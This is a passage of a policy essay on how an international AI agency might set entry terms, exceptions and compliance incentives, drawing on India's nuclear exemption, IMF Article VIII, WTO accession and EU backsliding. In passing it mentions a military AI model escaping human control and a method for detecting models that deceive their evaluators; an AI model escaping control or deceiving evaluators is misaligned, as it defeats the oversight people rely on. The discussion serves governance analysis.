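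A time limit should cover the whole application. If Hungary had been allowed 90 days for each of Ukraine's six clusters, it could have taken almost 18 months without missing a deadline. The agency could give each member a single period to raise all its objections, and allow new ones later only if the applicant's conduct changed. A rule like this would also have protected North Macedonia from meeting one neighbour's demand only to face another's.

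These rules would all work less well against a member that the agency needs to keep. China might leave if a majority gave Taiwan a vote, and the United States might leave if a majority admitted Iran. Both would probably demand a formal veto before they joined, as the five permanent members did at the UN. The founders could try to limit that veto to voting rights and access to secrets. An applicant that either power opposed could then still file its register and receive inspectors, even if it had to wait years for voting rights.

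## When do regimes bend their rules for a state they need?

The United States and China might want special terms, as India did under the nuclear regime. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group still exempted it from the rule that a buyer must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear facilities.

That rule did not apply to the five recognised nuclear powers, but India had tested too late to count as one, so it could have complied only by giving up its weapons. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed instead that India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspectors, while the United States would try to change its own law and the group's rules. The US government wanted India as a partner as China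 grew stronger, and American companies hoped to sell it reactors.

### What India gave and what it kept

India's Ministry of External Affairs set out the country's Separation Plan in *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006). India offered safeguards on 14 of the 22 ordinary power reactors it was running or building, which would raise the share of capacity under safeguards from 19% to 65% by 2014. Four of the 14 were already under safeguards, and two were Russian reactors under construction. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, counted the other eight as additions to the safeguarded total.

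| Subject | What India gave | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Safeguards on 14 of 22 | Eight reactors outside, and the sole right to decide which future ones are civilian |
| Breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they use | Safeguards on future breeders it calls civilian | Two breeders at Kalpakkam outside |
| Inspectors' powers | An Additional Protocol for civilian facilities | No access for inspectors to undeclared sites |
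| Nuclear tests | A continued voluntary moratorium | No treaty obligation not to test |
| Material for weapons | Willingness to negotiate a treaty ending production | Continued production |
| Exports | The group's guidelines, and no enrichment or reprocessing technology for states without it | Its own enrichment and reprocessing plants |

India could leave a harmless facility off the civilian list just because it was inside a larger complex of strategic importance. But India agreed to close CIRUS, the reactor that made the plutonium for its first nuclear test.

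Several of these promises required little change from India in 2008, because it had declared its testing moratorium in 1998 and passed a stricter export control law in 2005.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted an American draft of the exemption by consensus after three days of talks in Vienna, according to its *NSG Public Statement* (2008). WILPF, a women's peace organisation, complained that the United States had put "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that had opposed the deal. China also opposed it but did not want to be the only holdout, according to the Atlantic Council's *India and the NSG*. Any of these governments could have blocked the exemption, but only by openly defying the United States.

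### Exempt but not a member

India then joined three of the export control groups: the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. India could show that it had the export controls all three require. China belongs to none of them, so it could not veto India's entry.

China had a veto in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and used it when members met in Seoul in June 2016. Its negotiator, Wang Qun, insisted that applicants must have signed the NPT. If the group allowed exceptions, he warned, "the international non-proliferation order will collapse", as Business Standard reported.

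Accounts differ widely on how isolated China was. Business Standard's sources counted 38 members in favour of considering India's application and at least ten siding with China, while The Express Tribune reported that 47 of the 48 had supported India a day earlier. The Indian think tank ORF (2016) said about 40 favoured immediate entry. Brazil, Mexico and Switzerland wanted the group to announce membership criteria at the same time.

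Membership would have been a bigger concession than the exemption that let members sell to India, because India could then have vetoed later applicants, including Pakistan. Some doubts have also grown since the exemption. By 2024 several important suppliers reportedly did not want to admit India yet, even though some supported it in principle, partly because they had found India difficult to work with in the groups it had joined.

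The Nuclear Suppliers Group still had 48 members in May 2026 and still required comprehensive safeguards as a condition of supply, according to its presentation at that month's NPT review conference. In June, Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. India has had most of the commercial benefits of membership for 18 years without a vote in the group.

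### Did the exemption bring India under the rules?

India kept to its timetable. The last two of the 14 reactors came under safeguards in December 2014, according to the list in the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2020). By 2020 India had added six more, including four it had designed itself, which no foreign supplier could have insisted on inspecting. India had a reason to keep adding reactors because it has little domestic uranium and suppliers may sell it fuel only for reactors under safeguards. India has also not tested a weapon since 1998, but its moratorium began long before the exemption, so the exemption can explain little of this.

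In 2026 India started one reactor that is open to inspection under the arrangement and one that is not. *First criticality for Indian plant* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that Rajasthan 8, which is on the IAEA's list, began its first chain reaction on 30 November. *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (IPFM, 2026) reports that the larger of the two Kalpakkam breeders reached the same stage in April, more than 15 years late. India can use the breeder to make plutonium that no inspector will count, but it does not expect to open the plant that will reprocess the spent fuel until December 2029.

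India's civilian and military nuclear programs are also not clearly separated. In *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs*, Robertson and Carlson describe a third category of facilities that are civilian but not under safeguards. They warn that some civilian facilities, even when operating under certain provisions of the safeguards agreement, may add to India's stock of uninspected material that it could use in weapons. A diplomat in Vienna quoted by Williams (2016) feared that India could easily divert civilian supplies within complexes that inspectors do not see.

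India would not even need to divert anything:

uranium left for weapons = domestic production + imports − fuel for power reactors

Suppose a country mines 400 tonnes of uranium a year and its power reactors need 350, which leaves 50 for weapons. If it imports 250 tonnes for the inspected reactors, it has 300 tonnes of its own uranium available for weapons. The imports would help the weapons programme even if inspectors confirmed that every imported tonne stayed in civilian use.

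It is hard to tell how much this has mattered. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had about 190 warheads in early 2026, according to Beijing Bulletin's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan*. India had 60 to 70 in 2008, but Pakistan's arsenal also grew, from about 60 to about 170 by 2025, without any exemption. A reactor that makes plutonium for weapons also needs far less uranium than a fleet of power stations, so a shortage may not have held India back much.

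Suppliers have gained less than they hoped. Australia agreed to sell uranium to India only in July 2026 (Dutta, 2026, *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*). An Indian law that could make suppliers liable for accidents deterred American companies, none of which has yet built a reactor in India under the deal. In August 2026, India was still working to open its nuclear sector to private and foreign investors (The Express Tribune, 2026, *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology*).

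### Did it teach other states to wait?

Pakistan, which is also outside the NPT and has nuclear weapons, asked the United States for a similar deal and did not get one. It applied to join the suppliers' group in May 2016, a week after India, and has called for criteria that apply equally to every state outside the treaty. A network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear weapons technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, which gave many members a separate reason to hesitate.

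China supplied Pakistan with much of what the Nuclear Suppliers Group would not. It had already built one reactor at Chashma and agreed to build a second before it joined the group in 2004. It later supplied two more there and two much larger ones at Karachi, and in December 2024 work began on a fifth at Chashma. China argues that agreements it made before joining cover the later sales, but the United States disputed this. The reactors China supplied are under safeguards, but Pakistan's military facilities are not. This trade began before India's exemption, but the exemption probably made it harder for the governments that had approved it to object.

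The exemption seems to have done more damage to talks on a treaty to end production of material for nuclear weapons. India had promised to support such a treaty, but Pakistan has blocked negotiations since 2009, arguing that access to foreign uranium would let India build a larger stockpile. Pakistan might have objected anyway, since its stockpile was already smaller than India's.

There is little evidence that India's exemption changed what other states did. No state is known to have left the NPT because of it. Israel suggested general criteria for states outside the treaty in 2007, while India's deal was pending, but never received an exemption. However, this is a weak test of whether exceptions encourage states to wait for better terms, because almost every state had already joined the NPT by 2008.

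India also lost a lot by waiting. Singh described the decision as the end of "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream" in his *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008). For a government that discounts the future by 10% a year, a benefit worth 10 when it arrives is worth 7.5 at the start if the wait is three years, but only 0.4 if the wait is 34 years, the time between India's first test and its exemption.

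Concessions to one state would be a bigger problem for an AI agency, because at first nearly every state would be outside it and still deciding whether to join. If the agency gave one large holdout easier terms after three years, the others could reasonably expect the same. The missile regime offers a small example, in which Ukraine got softer terms after Russia did.

### How to write an exception

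The founders of an AI agency could negotiate a waiver for one country or publish criteria that any holdout could meet. A waiver is quicker but invites the complaint Pakistan makes. Krepon (2016) argues in *Club Membership* that a candidate's actions and support for non-proliferation matter more than whether it has signed the NPT. China also called for guidelines on admitting states outside the treaty, according to DW's *India's unsuccessful NSG bid*, although in Seoul this helped it delay India's admission.

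General criteria are fair only if nobody has written them to fit one applicant. The criteria that Brazil, Mexico and Switzerland wanted would have matched India's record, according to ORF. An AI agency should also make sure that an exception for one state does not tempt members to leave and rejoin on easier terms. It could give fewer chips and no vote to states that accept only partial inspection.

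India received its exemption in September 2008 and placed its first facilities under the new safeguards agreement in October 2009, but it brought its Additional Protocol into force only in July 2014. The suppliers limited their risk by allowing sales only to facilities under safeguards, so India benefited more as it placed more facilities under safeguards. They attached no such incentive to the protocol, which may be one reason it took almost six years. An AI agency could copy the part that worked by allowing chip sales only to data centres that inspectors had already visited.

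The exemption is weakest in how it deals with India breaking its promises. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lets any member that sees a problem call a meeting, where the members could agree to stop sales. But nothing ends automatically, even after a nuclear test. Under American law, a test would end the waiver that allows US nuclear trade with India, but Russia or France could continue selling.

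India had also protected itself against a cut-off of nuclear fuel. The United States promised to support a fuel reserve that could cover disruptions over the lifetime of India's reactors, and India reserved the right to take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign supplies stopped. India had promised permanent safeguards, yet the government told parliament in *Nuclear Facilities Under IAEA Safeguards* (Department of Atomic Energy, 2018) that its agreement had "adequate provisions for termination" at individual facilities.

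Suppliers can also change an exception. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology, and India protested that this went back on its "clean waiver" of 2008, according to domain-b's *India expects NSG members to abide by 2008 clean waiver* (2011). But the waiver had left sales of this technology subject to the group's ordinary rules. An AI agency should state which rules it may later change, or the state will assume that none of them can change.

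A breach should stop chip sales without ending inspections. The agency could suspend sales 30 days after inspectors reported a violation unless two-thirds of members voted to continue them. A supplier that wanted to keep a good customer would have to persuade most of the other members.

### Civilian and military computing

Suppose a country with leading AI developers offers to open its civilian data centres to inspectors but keeps its military ones closed. It has a million H100s, and 80% of them are in civilian data centres. That is a larger share than the 65% India offered, but it leaves 200,000 chips uninspected. At full speed, those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, as much computation as some of the largest training runs of 2025, in about six days. At 40% of full speed, they would need about two weeks.

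The share of chips under inspection is therefore a poor measure, and the agency would need to limit the number outside inspection instead. Closed sites could hold only about 3,200 H100s, the same limit as in a country that inspectors visit once a year, because a larger number could perform 10²⁶ FLOP within the year. The American and Chinese armed forces would almost certainly want more.

India's split between civilian and military nuclear facilities worked better partly because its aim was modest. India and the United States had agreed that the purpose was "not to constrain India's strategic programme", so inspectors only had to keep foreign supplies out of it. An AI agency would presumably want to prevent dangerous models whoever trained them, since a military model that escaped human control would be at least as dangerous as a commercial one.

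The agency would also miss much of what passed between the civilian and military sides. An army could copy a model from an inspected company, train it further on secret data and use it for cyberattacks. A developer could test a forbidden training method in a military data centre and bring only the results back. Importing chips for hospitals and banks would free the country's own chips for military use, just as imported uranium can free domestic uranium for weapons.

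If a government alone decided which sites were military, as India's does, it could also protect a company from inspection. Many cloud providers serve both businesses and defence ministries, so a rule like India's exclusion of anything within a larger strategic complex could keep inspectors out of a huge commercial data centre because of one military customer. The agency should instead fix the list of military sites when the country joins and require notice before any chips move to them.

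The agency could estimate the military total without entering a base, using the same accounts that would reveal unexplained chips. Any chip missing from the civilian register could be in military hands, so the number missing gives an upper limit if the sales records are complete. This method would work well for the United Arab Emirates, which imports its advanced chips, but less well for China, which could under-report what its own factories make. To check China's total, inspectors would need access to those factories, or permission to count chips at military sites without seeing what the chips run. They might also check that the connections between the chips were too slow for efficient large-scale training.

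Inspecting civilian data centres would still be a useful first step, because private companies now do most frontier training. But the agency would have to offer the United States and China the same terms and set an end date for the exception. Otherwise each would have a reason to move its most advanced projects into the data centres that inspectors could not enter.

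## Do strict conditions change states, or only select those that already comply?

Much of India's good conduct began before its exemption, so the exemption did not cause it. The regime may not have caused ordinary members' good conduct either. A regime constrains a state if joining, or preparing to join, changes how the state behaves. It screens if its conditions admit states that would have complied anyway and deter the rest. Members obey the rules in both cases, so their compliance alone does not show whether a regime constrains or screens.

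### A hundred states

Suppose 100 states may join an AI agency that requires outside testing of large models. Forty already require such tests. Introducing them would cost another 40 states 3 units each and the last 20 states 8 units each. As in the external incentives model of EU enlargement, a state joins if the benefits of membership exceed the cost of complying.

| Value of membership | Members | Members that changed | Members that comply | Outsiders that comply |
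|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 80 | 40 | 100% | 0% |
| 9 | 100 | 60 | 100% | No outsiders |

The agency could truthfully announce perfect compliance in all three cases, including the one where it changed nobody. Comparing members with outsiders doesn't help, because the gap is 100 percentage points whether membership is worth 2 or 5. The comparison that matters is with what the same states would have done without the agency:

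effect on members = share that comply − share that would have complied anyway

This gives 0 points when membership is worth 2, 50 points when it is worth 5 and 60 points when it is worth 9. But nobody can observe what a member would have done if it had not joined.

Comparing each state before and after it joins can also mislead. Suppose new software makes testing free. The 40 states in the middle group start testing, and since membership now costs them nothing, they join. The records would show that 40 states changed at about the time they joined, although the agency did not cause the change.

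### Treaties that require little

In the early 1990s, several researchers found that states generally kept their treaty commitments even when nobody punished violations. They concluded that governments needed clearer rules and more technical help, and that enforcement mattered little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, objected that governments mostly choose to make treaties they can easily keep.

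They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She attends 15 concerts there and 15 in a district that made no cuts, and counts about the same number of mistakes in each. She concludes that rehearsals waste money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

Downs and his co-authors call the difficulty of a treaty its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Many arms agreements were shallow by this measure. The SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union would have let their nuclear arsenals grow by 50 to 70%, roughly as both already planned. Governments made most of their early cuts in the gases that damage the ozone layer before they ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required the cuts. (They later turned it into a much stricter agreement, so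 a treaty can start shallow and deepen.)

The START treaty of 1991 seems to have required more change, because it cut American and Soviet warheads by about 40%. But the Soviet Union was collapsing, and it is hard to say how many warheads it would have kept without the treaty.

Governments have more reason to cheat on a demanding treaty. In a simple model of two countries with 100% tariffs, Downs and colleagues calculate that the threat of a two-period trade punishment can sustain a 5% tariff cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. A high compliance rate may therefore mean only that governments avoided promises they could not enforce.

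An AI agency could easily credit its conditions for behavior that predated them. If it required developers to publish a safety framework, and all the leading developers already did so, it would have perfect compliance on its first day. The agency should record what each applicant does and plans to do before talks begin, so that it has a baseline for later comparison.

### The dispute over currency controls

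The most detailed argument about screening concerns Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts this article promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest. If a Kenyan company owes a German supplier a million euros, for example, Kenya's government may not stop it from buying the euros. Members can put off this promise indefinitely but cannot take it back once made. The IMF offers no direct reward for accepting.

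*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) studied 133 countries over an average of 20 years each, controlling for economic conditions that tempt governments to restrict payments, such as slow growth and unstable export prices. A country that had accepted Article VIII had a 69% chance of imposing restrictions, compared with 87% for an otherwise identical country that had not. The gap reached 27 percentage points soon after a country had lifted earlier restrictions.

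Simmons thinks governments complied to protect their reputation with investors and traders. IMF pressure is a less convincing explanation, because countries borrowing from the IMF were more likely to restrict payments.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, returned to the same data. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for those that had not. But much of the change came before acceptance. Among countries that eventually accepted, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the last four years beforehand. The IMF usually urged a country to accept only after it had removed most or all of its restrictions, so acceptance may mainly have certified a reform the government had already chosen.

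A government that believes in open markets is more likely both to accept Article VIII and to avoid restrictions, but nobody can measure that belief directly. To account for such unmeasured causes, von Stein built a model that estimates both decisions together and lets these causes affect both. In this model, acceptance made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the first year after it had lifted its controls. From the second year on, the effect was almost zero, whereas a standard model estimated it at 23 points.

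Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. A government normally accepts a treaty only if it expects to comply, but its promise can still restrain it later when it is tempted to break the rules. They also count reforms made before acceptance as a possible effect of the treaty. For example, a finance minister who scraps currency controls to accept Article VIII has changed policy because of the treaty.

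Von Stein doubted this possibility, partly because some countries restored restrictions about two years after accepting. A government that had reformed to build a reputation would be unlikely to damage it so soon. But one that had reformed only to get in might restore its restrictions once admitted, so an entry condition with weak follow-up could also produce this relapse.

The reply's statistical criticism is more damaging. The model included a variable marking the years after acceptance, which so perfectly identified the countries that had accepted that the estimates could not be reliable. When Simmons and Hopkins reran the model without any link between the unmeasured causes, the estimated effect rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points in the first year and from 12.9 to 16.4 in the second. Selection therefore accounted for about four points. Most of the disagreement with the original study came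 from other choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restrictions.

They then tried a method closer to a medical trial, comparing countries that accepted Article VIII with similar countries that did not. For the 66 countries that accepted, they looked for matches that had restricted payments exactly as often in the previous four years and showed similar signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66. A year after acceptance, the countries that had accepted were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches.

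That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43 points, and it leaves out about a third of the countries. Matching also cannot control for a new finance minister who decides both to accept Article VIII and to lift controls. But in one of the matched samples, 66% of the countries that accepted still had restrictions a year earlier, so most had not reformed long before accepting.

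Together, the three studies suggest that screening explains a good part of the raw 50-point gap. Acceptance itself probably had some effect, though the estimates range from almost nothing after the first year to about 24 points.

### Nuclear weapons

The NPT is harder to assess because a government that does not want nuclear weapons loses little by renouncing them. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu used countries' records of joining treaties to estimate how willing each was to accept such commitments. Among countries estimated to be similarly willing, those that had ratified the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

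*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the American think tank CSIS, draws on research to suggest two reasons the treaty may limit proliferation. The treaty gives states better information about one another, which makes cheating riskier, and domestic politics can help hold a government to its promise.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Of 13 quantitative studies counted in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The article also discusses whether statistics can answer the question. Nearly every state has joined and few have ever tried to build a bomb, so researchers have few useful comparisons. They would have even fewer for a treaty on frontier AI, which only a handful of countries develop.

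### Did harder WTO entry bring larger gains?

The terms of entry to the world trade system varied much more, which makes their effect easier to study. Allee and Scalera found that trade rose for members that had to open their markets to join, but not for those that faced few demands. If strict terms changed nothing, the first group should have gained no more than the second.

*Is Bitter Medicine Good for You?* (Tang and Wei, 2006) found a similar pattern in growth and investment, which rose more around the time of entry in countries that faced a rigorous procedure. In the version published in 2009, these countries' economies ended up about 20% larger than they would otherwise have been. Countries that joined under the easy rule for former colonies did not benefit.

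*Committing to Grow* (Brotto, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) studies 150 economies and stresses that WTO accession involves reforms well beyond trade. An earlier analysis by three of the four economists put the permanent gain at 30% of GDP.

Strict conditions may not have caused all of these large gains. Many countries that went through hard accessions were former communist states recovering from economic collapse, and some of that recovery would have happened anyway. Pelc found that applicants with valuable markets got stricter terms, and such countries may also have had more to gain from trade. The former colonies that entered easily were often poor and had little to export. The evidence still suggests that strict conditions changed states, because several studies agree and the gains went to countries that had to do more.

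*Does the WTO Help Member States Clean Up?* (2014) tested whether developing countries became more open and less corrupt, especially during accession. It reports no sharp improvement during accession, only gradual improvement among members. WTO rules do not deal with corruption directly. An AI agency that wants better model testing should require it directly rather than expect it to follow from a chip register.

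The agency could also collect better evidence than any of these researchers had. If 60 small countries applied and it could process only 20 in the first year, it could choose the 20 by lot and compare them with those still waiting. Countries in the queue might already be preparing to join, in which case the comparison would understate the effect. The results also wouldn't apply to the United States or China.

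### Who stays out?

The International Criminal Court tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, so it is most useful in countries whose leaders might commit them. *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court* (2013), by Terrence Chapman and Stephen Chaudoin, examined which countries had joined. It found that democracies with little internal violence were the most likely to join, while non-democracies with weak legal systems and a history of political violence tended to stay out. The United States, China, Russia and India are not members either.

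Beth Simmons and Allison Danner argued in 2010 that some governments with recent civil wars joined the International Criminal Court to constrain themselves. Some may have, but their motives are hard to determine. Uganda, for example, joined in 2002 and soon asked the court to investigate the rebels it was fighting.

An agency could attract more states with milder terms. Suppose it halves the testing requirement in the earlier example, which also halves the costs to 1.5 and 4. Each state that changes now makes half the improvement:

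| Value of membership | Strict terms: members | Strict terms: improvement | Mild terms: members | Mild terms: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 5 | 80 | 40 | 100 | 30 |
| 9 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 30 |

Improvement here is measured in full changes, so 40 states that each make half the required change count as 20. Mild terms produce more improvement than strict ones only when membership is worth little. A new agency with few benefits to offer might therefore start with mild terms and tighten them as membership becomes more valuable. However, meeting half of a requirement is not always half as useful, because a register that lists half of a country's chips could omit the half that poses the danger.

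Some evidence suggests that larger bodies achieve less. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* finds that the WTO and its predecessor each had its greatest effect on trade when it had the fewest members. As more countries joined, the effect shrank and eventually became statistically insignificant. Newcomers may have weakened the rules, but the early members also included some of the largest trading economies, and later ones may have had less trade to add.

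Downs and colleagues suggest that a regime could admit only states that will rarely need to break its rules, which would let those members set and enforce a higher standard. They say they do not know whether states have to choose between strict rules and wide membership.

Political ties also affect who joins, alongside the strictness of the terms. Davis and Wilf found that shared political interests drew countries into the world trade system before those countries had adopted free trade. An AI agency could likewise attract allies that don't yet meet its conditions, while a more careful country stays out because it distrusts the founders.

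### When the costliest states hold the chips

Most international regimes can work with some holdouts. If 80 of 100 countries protect their own rivers from pollution, most of the world's rivers benefit. Holdouts are a bigger problem in AI, because the states with the most to lose by complying are likely to be those with the most chips. These states have the largest companies and the most ambitious projects to restrict.

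Suppose the 40 states that already comply hold 5% of the world's AI chips, the next 40 hold 15%, and the 20 costliest hold 80%:

| Value of membership | Members | Chips covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 5% |
| 5 | 80 | 20% |
| 9 | 100 | 100% |

If membership is worth 5, four-fifths of all states would be members and all of them would comply, but they would hold only a fifth of the chips. The agency should therefore publish the share of chips it covers alongside its number of members.

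Holdouts would also make membership less attractive to everyone else. MIRI lists several ways this could happen. Researchers could move to countries without restrictions, and companies there could undercut competitors that pay for safety. Members would have to spend money watching outsiders, and a member could secretly move a forbidden project abroad.

The value of membership may therefore depend on who else joins. Suppose membership is worth 2 for its practical benefits, plus 7 if every state joins, so that nobody has to fear a dangerous project elsewhere. If all 100 states join, membership is worth 9, and even the 20 states with the highest costs have reason to stay. If those 20 stay out, it is worth only 2, and the middle 40 leave as well. The same states with the same costs could end up with an agency of 100 members or one of 40.

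Under a starting rule like the International Copper Study Group's, the duties would begin only once states with, say, 90% of the chips had joined. The middle group could then commit without fearing that it would be the only one restrained. But any state with more than 10% of the chips could prevent the duties from starting by not joining.

### Can a coalition restrain outsiders?

MIRI argues that an agreement could work without every state joining, provided that its members control the supply of chips. Besides TSMC and ASML, the bottlenecks include SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, which dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for an outsider to make state-of-the-art AI hardware if the United States, China and their close allies all joined.

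Members would refuse to sell outsiders chips or chip-making equipment, and would monitor their own data centres so that nobody could rent them for a forbidden project. They would also ban their citizens from funding, teaching or assisting dangerous research anywhere in the world. Former AI developers would get paid jobs in safer research, making them more expensive for an outsider to recruit. If an outsider still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would first impose sanctions and could then launch cyberattacks and seize or disable hardware.

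This plan would let an agency do without many states that have few chips. It does not solve the problem of states with many chips, because most of them must join for the plan to work. MIRI calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. It proposes to win them over with trade and access to technology from the United States and China, which assumes that those two have already agreed.

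The plan also assumes that outsiders will fall behind. MIRI expects their chips to wear out and become obsolete, but training methods may improve faster than chips fail:

change in what an outsider can train per year = share of chips still working × yearly gain in efficiency

Suppose an outsider has 1,000 H100s and loses 20% of them each year. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the outsider's effective training capacity still grows by a factor of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 a year. Today, its chips would need more than three years at full speed to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. After five years, it would have only about 330 chips but could train an equally capable model in about 15 days.

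This is a pessimistic case, since the outsider would need to discover or steal every improvement. MIRI's ban on efficiency research is meant to prevent that, and MIRI expects a country with little computing power to need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage. But by this calculation, chip controls would not work for long if the research ban failed.

Members would have to keep refusing profitable sales as well. China kept selling reactors to Pakistan after joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and a chip-exporting country could find similar reasons to supply an ally. Chips would also be easier to smuggle than reactors, since a few hundred would fit in a truck.

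MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat states that pursue dangerous technology. Sanctions and sabotage delayed Iran, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions. A similar failure would be far more serious if, as MIRI believes, one superintelligence could kill everyone. MIRI accepts that a pause without global coverage cannot eliminate the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

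### What screening is good for

An agency that changed none of its members could still be useful, because a state's acceptance of its conditions would be some evidence that the state intends to comply. von Stein suggests that providing such evidence may be one of the IMF's main roles under Article VIII. If qualifying takes money and political effort, governments that do not intend to comply will often not try to join.

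For this to work, a condition has to cost a dishonest state more than an honest one:

cost to an honest state < value of membership < cost to a dishonest state

A chip register with surprise inspections burdens an honest government less than one with a secret project. The honest government has to pay some clerks and accept inspections, while the other risks exposure. A high membership fee does not separate the two, because it costs both the same and mainly keeps out poor countries.

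Better information about members would make it safer to share secrets, such as a method for detecting when a model deceives its evaluators. Suppose 20% of interested states plan to misuse what they learn. Sharing the method with an honest state brings a benefit of 1, and sharing it with a dishonest one does damage of 10:

expected value without screening = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2

Now suppose every honest state passes the entry test and three-quarters of the dishonest ones fail or stay away. Only about 6% of members would then be dishonest:

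expected value with screening = 0.94 × 1 − 0.06 × 10 = +0.34

Sharing is now worthwhile, even though the test has not changed any state's behavior. It would still be unwise to share something whose misuse could do damage of 100, such as instructions for defeating every known safeguard.

Membership also affects how governments respond to a suspected violation. Kaplow (2015) used countries' memberships in nuclear non-proliferation agreements to estimate their attitudes to the spread of nuclear weapons. A state's pattern of memberships significantly affected whether other governments took costly action against it when it sought a bomb. He argues that governments look for signs of whether pressure will change the state's behaviour and how harmful it would be to let the violation continue. An AI agency's members could similarly use entry records to decide where to send scarce inspectors.

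The founders should not assume that a state that refuses to join is planning a dangerous project. Malawi might stay out because it cannot afford a regulator, and a rival state might fear that inspectors would pass its secrets to the founders.

An entry test also mainly measures the government in office at the time. Slovakia would have looked like a poor candidate in early 1998 and a promising one by the end of the year, because voters replaced Mečiar's government in between.

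## What keeps a state compliant once it is in?

A government that passes an entry test can lose the next election to a party that wants to undo its reforms. Political scientists call it backsliding when a member retreats from standards it met to join. By then the organisation has already granted its main reward, membership, and may be unable to take it back. The European Union's treaties, for example, do not allow it to expel a member.

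A member still has reason to keep a costly promise if:

benefits it could lose × chance of losing them > gain from breaking the promise

In the earlier example, a candidate government could expect to gain 8 and lose 3 by accepting an independent prosecutor. Once the government has joined, the EU might only be able to withhold funds worth 4, with a 25% chance that the other members will agree to do so. Dismissing the prosecutor would then spare the government the loss of 3 and risk an expected loss of only 1, so it would gain by doing so. If the chance of losing the funds were 80%, the expected loss would be 3.2, and the government would probably keep the prosecutor.

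### The first years after EU enlargement

The early evidence from the EU was reassuring. *Why No Backsliding?* (Levitz and Pop-Eleches, 2010) compared 28 formerly communist countries between 1990 and 2007, by which time ten had joined the EU. It used ratings of political rights, elections, courts, political stability, the quality of government, the rule of law and corruption from the World Bank and Freedom House, an American non-profit that grades political freedom. It compared yearly changes in each rating, controlling for older differences such as religious heritage and how urban a country was.

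After joining, the new members still improved faster than other formerly communist countries in political rights, elections, government effectiveness and control of corruption. They did worse only on political stability, and that estimate was weak. Their progress was generally slower than before entry, so Levitz and Pop-Eleches describe them as "coasting along".

Other ties may have made up for some of the lost leverage. Countries that received more EU aid made more progress on political rights and government effectiveness, though not on corruption or the rule of law. Trade with the EU and foreign travel were both associated with faster progress against corruption. Travel may have raised people's expectations. In a 2008 survey of 1,200 Bulgarians, those with more experience of the West were no more likely to think officials corrupt, but they were less satisfied with their government's efforts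 against corruption.

The data cover less than four years of membership for the 2004 entrants and one year for Bulgaria and Romania. Fewer of the reforms may also have depended on EU pressure than people feared. When Levitz and Pop-Eleches allowed for the possibility that the EU had picked the most promising candidates, the estimated effect of its conditions before entry became much weaker. A country that reformed for its own reasons is less likely to stop once the EU no longer presses it to reform.

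### Hungary and Poland

Over a longer period, the record was much worse in Hungary and Poland. Viktor Orbán won a two-thirds majority in Hungary in 2010, and his party wrote a new constitution, forced many senior judges to retire and took control of much of the media. In Poland, the Law and Justice party won power in 2015, packed the constitutional court and created a body that could punish judges for their rulings. Both countries had met the Copenhagen criteria, but as Carnegie Endowment (2024) points out, meeting them did not guarantee that a member would stay democratic.

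*The democratic backsliding paradigm in enlarged European Union countries* uses ratings from V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy, to study 18 countries. It finds backsliding in Hungary, Poland, Serbia and Turkey, and less in the other 14. Attacks on courts and free expression came first. Hungary and Poland backslid despite plenty of EU aid, trade and travel, so those ties were not enough to stop a determined government.

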